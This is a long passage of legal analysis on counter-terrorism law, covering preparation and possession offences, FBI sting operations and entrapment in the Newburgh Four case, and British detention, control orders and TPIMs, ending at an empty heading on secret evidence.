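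In *R v Gul* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the definition of terrorism covers insurgents' attacks on soldiers in a war. A jury had convicted Mohammed Gul, a law student, of disseminating terrorist publications for posting videos of insurgents attacking coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that such attacks should not count as terrorism, but the court found no exception for them in the words of the Act. The justices were uneasy about this result. Prosecutions under these Acts need official consent, usually from the Director of Public Prosecutions, and the court warned that by relying on this requirement to limit prosecutions, Parliament was in effect leaving an appointed official to decide which conduct to treat as criminal.

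German law defines the offence of preparation more narrowly. Section 89a of the Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by six months to ten years in prison, to prepare a serious act of violence that endangers the state. It lists the kinds of preparation that count, such as training with weapons or explosives, obtaining them, or acquiring the materials essential to make them. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the section but required that the person already be firmly resolved to carry out the violence. German criminal law often accepts a weaker state of mind, in which someone foresees a result as possible and comes to terms with it, but the court held that punishing preparation on that basis would be disproportionate. The details of the attack can still be undecided, as they can under section 5.

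The undecided buyer would therefore be innocent under section 89a, even though the chemicals may well be materials of the kind it lists. He should also be innocent under section 5, since he has not formed an intention. But the British Act does not specify how settled an intention has to be, and the jury has to decide whether a man who talked about an attack meant it.

### Possession

Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess any article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. On a literal reading, a court could convict someone on suspicion alone unless he proved his innocence. But under another section of the Act, once the defendant produces some evidence that his purpose was innocent, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Hall concludes that in practice prosecutors must prove the purpose. The courts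 have also required a direct connection between the article and a terrorist act. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of a group of students who had collected extremist literature, because nobody had told the jury that it had to find such a connection.

Section 58 covers information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A railway timetable could be useful to a bomber, so the House of Lords narrowed the offence in *R v G and J* (2009). It held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation and be of a kind that gives practical help to terrorists. A bomb-making manual qualifies, but a published timetable or street map does not, whatever its owner plans to do with it. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew he had the document and what sort of information it contained.

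The judges did not require a terrorist purpose. G was a prisoner with a serious mental illness who had collected instructions for making explosives and drawn a plan for attacking an army centre. He said he wanted to provoke the prison staff. The House of Lords held that even if this was true, it was not a reasonable excuse, the only defence. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses, and has extended the offence to people who view such material online.

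Because a map and a timetable are ordinary objects, the liability of the man in the opening example depends on what he intends. Section 58 does not apply to him. Section 57 applies if he keeps the map for an attack, and section 5 applies if he bought it to prepare one.

### Membership and support

Membership offences do not require any plan. Section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to belong, or claim to belong, to an organisation that the Home Secretary has banned. Someone who joined before the ban has a defence if he has taken no part in the group's activities since. Inviting support for a banned group is a separate offence, and both offences carry a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison.

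Prosecutors in the United States rely more on the ban on giving "material support" to foreign organisations that the government has listed as terrorist. The ban covers money, weapons, training, expert advice and a person's own services, but not medicine or religious materials. In *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The party was on the list and was then fighting the Turkish state. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the government could prosecute the human rights group for this teaching.

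Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's other resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate. The ruling left Americans free to speak in favour of a listed group, as long as they did not coordinate with it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof, at least for speech and training of this kind, that the helper knew or intended that the help would further terrorism. The majority's argument works well for money, since a group can spend a dollar meant for a clinic on bullets, but it is weaker for a lesson in how to petition the United Nations, which a group can't convert into anything else.

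Britain has now extended this kind of liability beyond terrorism. In May 2026 the government proposed making it an offence to belong to, or raise support for, bodies that work for hostile foreign states. The *National Security (State Threats) Bill* was introduced on 9 June, and by late July Parliament was listing it as an Act (UK Parliament, 2026).

### Planning a mass killing without a cause

In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls and tried to murder eight other children and two adults at a dance class in Southport. The sentencing judge accepted that the attack was not terrorism in law, because there was no evidence that the attacker wanted to advance a cause. By then the government had asked Hall whether the definition should change.

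Hall advised against widening the definition of terrorism to cover extreme violence, because this would also widen the many powers that depend on it, including 14-day detention before charge and TPIMs, and the offences of encouraging terrorism. Someone who organised a fight between football hooligans could become a terrorist in law. Hall also saw no workable way to define "violence clearly intended to terrorise", a phrase the Prime Minister had used, since almost all violence terrifies somebody.

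Hall did find a gap in the criminal law. If police raided a house and found careful handwritten plans for a massacre, which the writer had shown to nobody, prosecutors could charge him only if they could prove a terrorist purpose. Hall proposed a new offence, worded much like section 5, for anyone who intends to kill at least two people and does anything to prepare for it. It would not require a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence would be life.

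Two intended victims is a low threshold for what ministers call a "mass casualty attack". A man who bought a knife to kill his former wife and her new partner would commit Hall's offence, but not if he planned to kill only her. Planning two murders is worse than planning one, but it is hard to see why planning one should remain lawful until he has almost begun the killing. A higher threshold would fit the label better but would exclude more planned killings.

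Ministers accepted the idea quickly but took longer to legislate. The BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*, published in July 2025, reported that Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, had described an offence modelled on section 5. In April 2026 her successor, Shabana Mahmood, promised in a Commons statement, *The Southport Inquiry*, to introduce it "as soon as parliamentary time allows". *The King's Speech 2026*, published by the Prime Minister's Office in May, placed it in a planned National Security Bill. The bill is separate from the Act on state threats and would apply mostly to England and Wales.

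That announcement describes the offence more loosely than Hall did. It would cover a lone individual who takes preparatory steps towards a mass casualty attack "without an ideological motive", subject to unspecified "appropriate safeguards". It sets no minimum number of victims and leaves unclear whether planning to maim people would count. If Parliament made the words about motive part of the offence, prosecutors would have to prove that a suspect had no ideology, and a man with a confused mixture of beliefs might escape both this offence and section 5. Hall's version avoids this problem by making motive irrelevant.

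In July 2026 the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) listed the legislation among the changes the government had "delivered", although its foreword said only that "we will legislate". The government changed that summer. Ghazi (2026), in *What is Before Parliament?*, explains that the session began on 13 May, that sessions usually last about a year, and that unfinished bills normally lapse when a session ends. Ministers can ask MPs to carry a government bill over to the next session, but only if it is still in the House where it started.

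Queensland took up a similar idea after gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach, in Sydney, on 14 December 2025. Its government's bill on antisemitism and firearms was debated at second reading on 5 March 2026. *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns out of the Hands of Terrorists* (Doolan, 2026), a government member's speech in that debate, describes a new offence of preparing or planning an attack likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Australian federal law already punished preparation for terrorist acts with up to life imprisonment. Doolan presented the new offence as a way to stop terrorists before they strike, but her description of it mentions no terrorist cause. The offence is broader than Hall's proposal because it also covers serious injury and sets no minimum number of victims.

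### The case against early liability

Critics object that preparation alone hurts no one. The same is true of many attempts, such as a shot that misses, but few people want to abolish the law of attempts. Under von Hirsch's rule, a legislature can fairly blame a person for preparation once he intends the crime and acts on that intention. Section 5 and Hall's proposal both meet that test. The objection is much stronger against section 58 and the material support ban, which can send people to prison for many years even if they never wanted anyone harmed. Defenders of those offences have to treat them more as controls on dangerous information and organisations than as judgements about what a person was going to do.

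Early liability also leaves people less time to change their minds. A man who buys a knife on Monday for a terrorist attack, then changes his mind and throws it away on Tuesday, has already committed the section 5 offence and has no defence of withdrawal. The Model Penal Code gives that defence even to people who have gone as far as an attempt, so a plotter in much of the United States can get closer to the crime and still escape liability by giving up. Parliament could add a similar defence to the new offence without much hindering the police, because a man they arrest while he is still preparing has not withdrawn. The defence would also give plotters a legal reason to stop. Some defendants would falsely claim to have given up, but Parliament could require them to prove it.

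The complaint about vague wording also applies to the test for attempts. Lord Bingham conceded in *Geddes* that the line between preparation and attempt is not always easy to recognise. "Any conduct in preparation" is easier to apply, but only because it covers almost anything, including buying a bus ticket. Such an act does little to confirm the person's intention, whereas the Model Penal Code requires the act to confirm it strongly. Hall, who supports a new offence, warns that crimes of this kind "hand major power to the authorities" and rely on them not making terrible mistakes about what someone intended. He writes that many young people share violent images and boast online about what they will do, but only a tiny fraction ever act.

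That power raises the concern about discretion from *Gul* again. Hall answers, from his work as reviewer since 2019, that police and prosecutors have used their discretion under the terrorism laws well, with rare exceptions. He attributes this to "a mature and defined system operating with a familiar threshold". The new offence would not start with such a system. Hall asks which police body would be responsible for violence-obsessed people who are not terrorists, and nobody had settled that question in 2025. His evidence therefore supports section 5 better than it supports his own proposal.

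### Grounds for stepping in early

Supporters reply that the police need a lawful ground to act before people die. BBC reports that section 5 has put dozens of people in prison. Hall cites MI5's count of 43 late-stage attack plots disrupted by MI5 and the police between March 2017 and October 2024. Neither figure shows how many of these people the police could have stopped using other offences, but it would be odd if the police could not charge a man they saw assembling a bomb.

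Police already have more power to stop attackers who have no ideology than ministers have suggested. Mahmood told MPs that for someone planning an attack without an ideology "there is no crime on the statute book". That is true of planning alone, but a court convicted the Northallerton boys, who had no ideology that prosecutors could rely on. Courts have also convicted lone men, including Damon Smith, who left a bomb on a London Underground train in 2016, and Kyle Davies, who tried to buy a pistol and ammunition on the dark web and was suspected of planning a massacre. In both cases prosecutors used ordinary offences of possessing weapons or explosives with intent to endanger life. The Southport attacker had an al-Qaeda manual, and prosecutors charged him under section 58, which requires no terrorist purpose. Police could have arrested him for the manual had they found it before the attack.

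The BBC article also goes too far when it says that police who found the Southport attacker researching a target could not have arrested him and charged him with a serious offence. Hall gives the example of a man whom police find with a crossbow, notes about an attack and material idolising the Columbine killers. They could arrest him on suspicion of terrorism because nobody would yet know his motive. The difficulty arises if detectives then find no terrorist cause, because prosecutors must charge him with another offence or let him go.

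Part of that gap may already have closed. When Hall wrote, the Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of possessing an offensive weapon with intent to use it for violence, in public or in private, with a maximum sentence of four years. The Bill became UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), dated 29 April 2026. Hall thought the weapon offence filled an important gap, but that four years was too short for someone planning to kill.

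A preparation offence would therefore matter most in two situations. If the man has a weapon, it would allow a much longer sentence. If he has only a written plan, it would allow a prosecution that is not possible now. The case for the offence is stronger in the first situation, because the weapon is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. In the second, a jury might have to decide from a notebook whether he was planning a massacre or imagining one, and he could face life imprisonment if the jury was wrong.

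## Proving intent when nothing has happened yet

Prosecutors rarely have trouble proving what someone meant to do when he has planted a bomb outside a station. If police arrest him a month earlier, there is no bomb, so prosecutors have to prove his intention from what he said, read and bought, and from the people he knew. They rely more on his words the earlier police arrest him.

Words are often poor evidence of a plan, because people threaten violence to impress friends, provoke strangers or let off steam. People also lie. In 2008 James Cromitie, a small-time drug dealer in Newburgh, New York, told an FBI informant that he had once bombed a police station. He had no history of violence. Colleen McMahon, the judge at his trial, wrote in *United States v. Williams* (McMahon, 2023) that he fed the informant "lie after lie about his past". The jury convicted him of a terrorist plot partly because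 of other things he had told the informant.

Search histories have a similar weakness. Someone who reads about the Columbine killers may want to copy them, or may be a frightened pupil or a novelist. Searches are stronger evidence of intent if they narrow over time, say from massacres in general to the opening hours of one building, and if the person has also spent money or taken risks that make little sense without a plan.

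It can be hard to tell whether a person's curiosity would have led to violence. Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014) describes Adel Daoud, a reclusive 17-year-old near Chicago who was reading about jihad online and asked his parents what terms like that meant. Undercover FBI employees met him on an Islamic forum and slowly developed a plot with him to attack a bar, so nobody can now know what he would have done without them.

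Prosecutors also use a defendant's opinions as evidence. Aziz (2023), in *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing “Homegrown Terrorism”*, objects that they treat old social media posts as proof that someone was willing to commit terrorism, although the US Constitution protects most extreme speech. A jury may still consider a protected opinion as evidence of such willingness, even though the government cannot punish the opinion itself.

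If police wait for better evidence, the suspect may attack before they stop him. A sting avoids this risk by letting him carry out what he believes is an attack, using a weapon that doesn't work. American prosecutors can still charge him with an attempt, because he believed the weapon would work.

### The Newburgh sting

Cromitie and three other men became known as the Newburgh Four. The informant in their case, Shahed Hussain, had agreed to work for the government to avoid deportation after a fraud conviction. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described what he did in its judgment on the men's appeal, *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013).

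The FBI sent Hussain to a mosque in Newburgh to look for disaffected Muslims who might be thinking of terrorism. He posed as a rich businessman, and the FBI gave him a house with hidden cameras. In June 2008 Cromitie walked up to him in the car park. Nobody recorded their conversation, but according to Hussain, Cromitie said that he wanted to die like a martyr and "do something to America".

On the FBI's instructions, Hussain then claimed to represent a Pakistani terrorist group. That autumn he recorded Cromitie ranting about Jews and Americans and, when asked, suggesting targets. But Cromitie did very little. When Hussain returned in February 2009 from two months in Pakistan, Cromitie told him, "I just dropped everything." The next day Hussain bought him a camera and drove him to photograph a military airfield. Cromitie later sold the camera to a neighbour. Hussain could not reach him for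 the next six weeks.

In April Cromitie, who was broke and out of work, called Hussain to say he needed money. Hussain reminded him that he could make $250,000. At various times Hussain also offered Cromitie a barber shop costing $70,000, a BMW and a family holiday in Puerto Rico. Hussain testified that the FBI had told him "to go a little bit harder on him". Within weeks Cromitie had found three lookouts, David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen, who were to get $5,000 each.

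Hussain took three of the men to a warehouse in Connecticut, where the FBI had stored fake bombs and missiles. McMahon later wrote that this trip across a state line turned what would have been a state crime into a federal one. On 20 May 2009 Hussain drove all four to the Bronx. He armed the bombs himself because Cromitie couldn't work out how. Cromitie put them in cars that the FBI had parked outside two synagogues, and agents arrested the men moments later.

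### Why the convictions stood

The men argued on appeal that the FBI had entrapped them. In American federal law, a defendant who claims entrapment must first show that the government induced the crime. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed to commit it, meaning he was ready and willing to do so before the government got involved. Human Rights Watch overstates the defendant's burden when it says he must also prove that he was not predisposed.

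The leading case is *Jacobson v United States* (1992). Government agents had written to a Nebraska farmer under false names for more than two years before he ordered child pornography from them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. A defendant's later conduct can help prove that disposition only if it was not a product of the government's approaches.

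The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, accepts three kinds of proof of predisposition: similar past crimes, a quick agreement to the proposal, or an "already formed design". Cromitie had committed no similar crimes and had wavered for months, so his conviction depended on whether he already had such a design.

Two of the three judges held that he did. They said that in a terrorism case, "a rather generalized idea or intent" to harm American interests is enough. They found that intent in his remarks at the first meeting and used his later recorded statements to show what he had meant. He had volunteered some of those statements. While watching television coverage of an attack in Mumbai, he said he would like to "get a synagogue," and he told Hussain more than once that the wish to act was his own.

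Jacobs (2013), in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, disagreed. "These are wishes, not designs," he wrote of Cromitie's first remarks. He thought the later statements mostly showed that Hussain's money and friendship had worked. In his view, entrapment means turning into action a general idea that would otherwise have remained an idle thought.

Jacobs's objection is hard to answer. If a general wish to hurt America counts as a design, most people who would interest an informant are predisposed, and the entrapment defence protects only people without violent opinions. But his test would sometimes acquit a man who would have welcomed a real recruiter. The majority doubted that al-Qaeda's recruits have particular targets in mind when a recruiter first finds them.

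All three judges upheld the convictions of the lookouts, who had agreed within days and seemed enthusiastic. One of them, David Williams, had bought a pistol. But the majority conceded in a footnote that someone who agrees promptly may have long waited for such an opportunity or may never have thought of it before. They tentatively suggested trusting juries to decide who would have agreed if a real criminal had asked.

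The men also asked the Second Circuit to follow the federal appeal court in Chicago, which had required that a defendant be in a position to commit the crime without the government's help. None of them could have obtained a missile on his own. The Second Circuit refused, reasoning that the government need not leave a willing man free until a real terrorist gives him a missile.

The defendants' other main argument was that the FBI's conduct was so outrageous that the trial violated due process. Courts almost never accept this argument. In *United States v. Cromitie*, McMahon (2011) found "some truth" in the complaint that the government created the criminal and then manufactured the crime, but she still refused to dismiss the case. The appeal court agreed with her, holding that feigned friendship, cash and coaching did not make the conduct outrageous enough, and that the men had not shown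 that $250,000 was more than the going rate for such an attack.

### The judge's second thoughts

McMahon had given all four men 25 years, the shortest sentence the law allowed. She ordered the release of the three lookouts in July 2023, and later that of Cromitie in *United States of America v. James Cromitie* (McMahon, 2024). She used a power to shorten sentences for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons. That power does not allow a judge to reconsider guilt, so the convictions stand.

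Her main reason was the missile plot, which carried the 25-year minimum. She had no doubt that the government had added it to the sting to secure that sentence, and FBI records showed that agents and prosecutors knew in advance it would trigger the minimum. She compared the case to drug stings in which agents invent a store of cocaine large enough to bring a long sentence. The government objected that Cromitie had recruited the others, planted the devices and made antisemitic remarks, but she released him.

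McMahon wrote that nothing about the crimes was the men's own doing. Her view went further than the appeal court's, which was that the idea of bombing synagogues had come from Cromitie. She also wrote that no later terrorism case in her district had been "handled in remotely the same manner", though this does not mean the FBI has stopped using stings.

### How common stings are

Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute studied 27 federal terrorism prosecutions, conducted more than 215 interviews and analysed the 494 cases on a Justice Department list of terrorism-related convictions. They acknowledge that the 27 cases are not a representative sample. Their evidence also leans towards the defence, because they asked to interview prosecutors in 22 cases and only seven current or former prosecutors agreed.

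The journalist Trevor Aaronson examined 508 defendants and found that 158 had been caught in stings. The informant led the plot in 49 of those cases, about one in ten of all the defendants.

Later researchers have found informants or stings in about half of the cases they studied. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) looked for signs of entrapment. They found some in most of the cases with an informant or undercover agent, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. Aziz counted only cases against Muslims, while the GW Program on Extremism's *GW Extremism Tracker* (2023) covers people charged over links to Islamic State.

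| Count | People or cases | With an informant or undercover agent | Stings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson (to 2011) | 508 | 243 (48%) | 158 (31%) |
| Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (to 2015) | 580 | 317 (55%) | Not counted here |
| Aziz (2001 to 2021) | 646 | Not counted here | At least 290 (45%) |
| GW Program on Extremism (2014 to June 2023) | 247 | 56% | Not counted here |

These figures measure different things. An informant may do no more than report what he hears, so the third column overstates the number of stings. Signs of entrapment, such as an informant proposing the crime, are not enough to establish legal entrapment. Still, the share of Islamic State cases that used informants has hardly changed. GW Program on Extremism's *Islamic State in America* (2020) put it at 58% three years earlier.

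Defendants in these cases rarely benefit from the entrapment defence. Aziz found that they raised it in 36 cases and failed every time. But *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) shows that the claim has contributed to some acquittals, hung juries and lighter sentences, and that prosecutors have dropped charges rather than face it at a retrial.

### English and European limits

In entrapment cases, English courts look mainly at what the police did, and much less at the defendant's character. Entrapment is not a defence in English law, but a judge can stop a prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords asked whether the police had done no more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime. Officers should normally have reasonable grounds to suspect the person, or criminal activity at a particular place, before they start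 an operation. A defendant's predisposition to commit the crime does not excuse improper police conduct.

The Lords decided two drug cases together. In one, Looseley had readily sold heroin to an undercover officer who phoned him, and his conviction stood. In the other, officers had supplied a man with cheap cigarettes and repeatedly pressed him for heroin, which he said he was not really into. The Lords held that the trial judge had been right to stop that prosecution.

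The European Court of Human Rights treats incitement by police as a breach of the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin, and he did. The court found that the officers had gone beyond investigating "in an essentially passive manner" and that nothing suggested he would have committed the crime without them. In *Ramanauskas v Lithuania* (2008), it added that prosecutors must disprove a claim of incitement unless the claim is wholly improbable. Human Rights Watch suggests that the American test may fall short of these standards.

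Under the English test, Cromitie's first remarks would probably have justified an investigation, if the judge believed Hussain's account of them. The months of pursuit and the offer of $250,000 to a man with no job would be much harder to defend as an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime. But under *Looseley* the court also considers how serious the crime is and how hard it is to detect by other means, so an English judge could still have let the case go ahead.

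### Would they have said yes to a real terrorist?

The best defence of stings is that they find people who would have accepted a real offer. The Second Circuit thought the airmen and worshippers were fortunate that only a government agent had approached Cromitie. It said the FBI would have been "derelict" if it had ignored a man who talked as he did.

This defence depends on how likely a real offer was. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people caught in stings would have said yes to a real recruiter, but only five would ever have met one. The stings would then stop about four people from joining a plot, and the other 96 would go to prison for a crime they would never otherwise have committed, unless some of them would have acted alone. Stings can help to estimate how many people would accept a real offer, but not how many would ever receive one. Even the estimate of how many would accept is unreliable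 if the informant offers more money or friendship than a real recruiter would.

Real recruiters and trainers exist. Human Rights Watch lists four high-profile American plots since 2001 that were not stings. In two, the attempted bombing of Times Square and a plan to bomb the New York subway, the plotters had trained with militants in Pakistan. But they had gone abroad to find help, while Cromitie did not follow up an offer made in his own town.

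The threat has also changed. *Recent arrest shows Islamic State's continued relevance* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, attributes Islamic State's influence mainly to online propaganda and reports that six of seven incidents it inspired in America in 2025 involved a teenager. An agent who only talks to a suspect online and waits to see whether he gets his own weapon would imitate that threat better than one who supplies missiles.

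The FBI's records could provide a better test by showing how many people its informants approached, what they offered, how many refused, and how many of those who refused later turned to violence. Researchers could also follow similar suspects whom agents watched but never tried to recruit. If almost none went on to plan an attack, most stings were probably catching people who would have done nothing. The comparison would need many cases, because attacks are rare and agents presumably use stings on the suspects who worry them most.

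Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk would change the law without waiting for such a study. They would require reasonable suspicion of criminal activity before an agent could induce anyone to commit a crime, and base the entrapment defence on how likely the defendant was to offend without government prompting. Cromitie would have had a strong case under that test. At his sentencing, McMahon said she believed "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that there would have been no crime if the government had not instigated it.

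## Control orders and other restrictions imposed without a conviction

Governments often suspect people on evidence that, unlike recordings from a sting, they can't present to a jury. Using it might endanger an informant or expose a report that a foreign intelligence service shared on condition that it stayed secret. British law also generally bars prosecutors from using intercepted phone calls at trial. After September 2001, ministers sought to restrain such suspects without trying them. They started with detention and later replaced it with restrictions on suspects living at home.

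### The Belmarsh detainees

Ministers first targeted foreigners they suspected of links to al-Qaeda. They would have preferred to deport these men, but the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) that a state may not send anyone, however dangerous, to a country where he faces a real risk of torture. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to detain a foreigner while it arranges his deportation, but not to hold him indefinitely if it has nowhere to send him.

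Ministers could get around this by using Article 15 of the Convention, which lets a state derogate from the right to liberty during a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", provided that its measures go no further than the situation strictly requires. Britain derogated in November 2001, the only European state to do so in response to the September 11 attacks. Parliament then let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals whom he reasonably suspected of being international terrorists and could not deport. Officials held most of the detainees in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. Detainees could leave if another country would take them, and two did, one for Morocco and one for France.

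Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the scheme in *A v Home Secretary* in December 2004. Eight accepted that ministers were entitled to find that an emergency existed. Lord Hoffmann disagreed because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation. He wrote that the real threat to it came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

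Seven of the other eight judges still ruled against the government, because the measure did not fit the emergency. Some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, but ministers had not asked for power to detain them. If watching and restricting British suspects was enough, the government had to explain why the same was not enough for foreign ones. The judges also found it odd that a dangerous terrorist could leave for France and carry on plotting there. They concluded that the detention was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. They quashed the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Such a declaration does not cancel an Act of Parliament, however, and the ruling did not free the men.

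The Strasbourg court agreed in *A v United Kingdom* (2009). It too deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency, but found the detention disproportionate because the policy treated foreigners differently without good reason. It awarded each successful detainee less than €4,000.

Both courts examined the measure much more closely than the claim that there was an emergency. This is understandable, since judges can't easily contradict an intelligence assessment but can see whether a policy fits its stated purpose. However, the reasoning left liberty less protected, because ministers could end the discrimination either by releasing the foreigners or by restraining British citizens as well, and they chose to restrain citizens.

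### From prison to house arrest

Parliament created control orders in the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which it passed on 11 March after an all-night dispute between its two Houses. The Home Secretary immediately placed the remaining detainees under control orders. The first orders were all against former detainees, but by October he had revoked nine and made a new one against a British citizen.

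The early orders were crude. One of the men, Abu Rideh, told a newspaper that he could not arrange to meet anyone but could talk to people he met by chance. He had been to an anti-war demonstration in Hyde Park the previous Saturday, and said he had come across it while playing football with his children. In April reporters learned that ten of the orders gave the same reason, a link to a supposed plot to use the poison ricin in London. The Home Office blamed a clerical error.

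The Act also provided for a harsher "derogating" order, which could amount to detention at home and required a new derogation from the right to liberty. Ministers never used it, so every control order imposed had to comply with that right. Much of the later litigation was about how restrictive an order could be before it breached the right.

TPIMs replaced control orders at the end of 2011, after a change of government and a review of counter-terrorism powers. The new measures were milder at first, but Parliament restored some of the lost powers in 2015, after two suspects escaped, and added more in 2021.

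| | Control order (2005–2011) | TPIM as passed in 2011 | TPIM since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for past involvement in terrorism | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Longest duration | 12 months, renewable without limit | 2 years, unless there is new terrorist activity | 5 years, unless there is new terrorist activity |
| Curfew | Up to 16 hours a day in practice | Overnight only | Any hours the minister sets, within the limits of the right to liberty |
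| Moving the suspect away from home | Yes | Not without his agreement | Yes, up to 200 miles (restored in 2015) |
| Phones and computers | Total ban possible | At least one of each allowed, with limits | At least one of each allowed, with limits |
| Drug and lie-detector tests | No specific power | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence for breach | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, or 10 for breaking a travel ban |

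### How a TPIM works

MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, assesses the suspect and passes its case to the Home Office. The Home Secretary must consult the police about whether there is evidence that could realistically support a prosecution. She must then meet the Act's tests of reasonable belief and necessity. Both the order and each measure in it must be necessary.

Except in urgent cases, the Home Secretary needs the High Court's permission first. The judge can hear her application without the suspect present and can refuse it only if her decision is "obviously flawed". The police then serve the order on the suspect. It may require him to live at a set address, obey a curfew, wear an electronic tag and report to a police station. It can also ban him from travelling abroad, using certain bank accounts or contacting named people. Officials may restrict visitors to his home and the devices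 kept there, which affects his family too.

The High Court then reviews the order at a full hearing and can quash all or part of it. In 2006, in a case about a man known as MB, the Court of Appeal told judges to decide for themselves whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but to give weight to the minister's view of which restrictions were necessary. Because the minister acts first, the suspect may live under the order for months before the full hearing.

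If a person under a control order breaks a condition without a reasonable excuse, prosecutors can charge him in an ordinary criminal court. The jury must be sure that he broke the condition, but need not consider whether he was ever a terrorist. Cerie Bullivant ran away while under a control order in 2007 and later gave himself up. A jury accepted that he had a reasonable excuse. Weeks later a High Court judge quashed the order because there were no reasonable grounds for suspecting him.

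### Civil orders with criminal penalties

Parliament had already tried this design on a much larger scale. From 1999, magistrates could make an anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO, imposing whatever bans they thought necessary to protect others. Breaking a ban was a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. In *McCann* (2002), three teenage brothers in Manchester argued that the proceedings for making an order were really criminal. The House of Lords held that they were civil, so magistrates could rely on hearsay from frightened neighbours. But because an order had serious consequences, the Lords required proof of the past behaviour to the criminal standard.

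Von Hirsch and Simester called such orders "two-step prohibitions". A court first sets rules for one person, and a second court punishes him if he breaks them. The breach may be an act that is harmless in itself, such as visiting a street or telephoning a friend. Parliament would never make it a crime for everyone to telephone that friend, and the ban applies without public debate.

Defenders answer that a personal ban gives clear warning. A man who knows which street he must avoid can stay out of prison by avoiding it, whereas the offence of preparing terrorist acts covers almost any conduct. This argument is fair when the conditions are few and specific, but weaker when a court imposes a long list on a disorganised person who is likely to break one by accident. Courts in England and Wales made about 24,400 ASBOs before the end of 2013, and 58% were breached at least once.

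Parliament abolished ASBOs the following year but continued to use similar orders. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a "respect order" for persistent anti-social behaviour, according to the government's summary. Under the ministers' proposal, courts need only find past misconduct on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the Lords required for ASBOs, and breach can lead to two years in prison.

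### When a curfew becomes detention

Long before control orders, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Guzzardi v Italy* (1980) that a state had deprived a man of his liberty without locking him in a cell. Italy had restricted Michele Guzzardi, a suspected member of the Mafia, to 2.5 square kilometres of Asinara, a small island off Sardinia. He spent about sixteen months there under a night curfew and had to report to the authorities twice a day. The court said that the difference between restricting movement and depriving someone of liberty is one of "degree or intensity", so judges must look at the whole situation, including how long it lasts and whom the person can meet.

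Whether a restriction counts as a deprivation of liberty matters because the Convention lists the only grounds on which a state may deprive someone of liberty. One ground covers detention that is reasonably necessary to stop a person committing an offence. The court said in *Guzzardi* that this means a specific offence, so a state cannot use this ground to detain a whole category of people because they seem inclined to crime.

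The House of Lords applied this approach to control orders in *JJ* (2007). Six men had to stay in one-bedroom flats for 18 hours a day. The Home Office chose the flats, mostly in areas the men didn't know, and had to approve any visitor in advance. The men could go out for the other six hours, but only within a set area and not to meetings arranged beforehand. By three votes to two, the Lords ruled that the men had been deprived of their liberty. The orders were invalid because the minister had no power to make them without a derogation.

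Lord Hoffmann dissented. He thought judges should limit "deprivation of liberty" to imprisonment and conditions very like it, because the Convention protects the right to liberty almost absolutely, and judges who stretched the right would feel pressure to dilute it. The majority gave more weight to how the men actually lived, largely alone and indoors.

On the same day, the Lords upheld curfews of 12 and 14 hours in other cases. Lord Brown, one of the majority in *JJ*, suggested that 16 hours would be acceptable, and the Home Office treated this as the limit. But the courts also considered factors other than a curfew's length. In *AP* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that a 16-hour curfew deprived a man of his liberty because the minister had also moved him to a town 150 miles from his family in London, where he was very isolated.

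A curfew too short to deprive someone of liberty can still breach their freedom of movement. In 2008 an Italian court put Angelo De Tommaso under special supervision for two years. He had to stay at home at night, keep away from bars and public meetings, lead an "honest and law-abiding life" and give no cause for suspicion. An appeal court cancelled the order after about seven months. In *De Tommaso v Italy* (2017), the Strasbourg court found no deprivation of liberty, since he could go out freely during the day. It did find a breach of his freedom of movement, because Italian law was too vague about who could receive such an order and what it required, including how to avoid giving cause for suspicion.

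Two years later Italy's Constitutional Court struck down one of the vague grounds, along with the penalty for failing to live honestly. The European Court's judgment has less force in Britain, which has never ratified the protocol on freedom of movement. British courts can ask similar questions about a TPIM under the right to private and family life, but that right gives governments more room to justify restrictions.

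### How much of the secret case a suspect must hear

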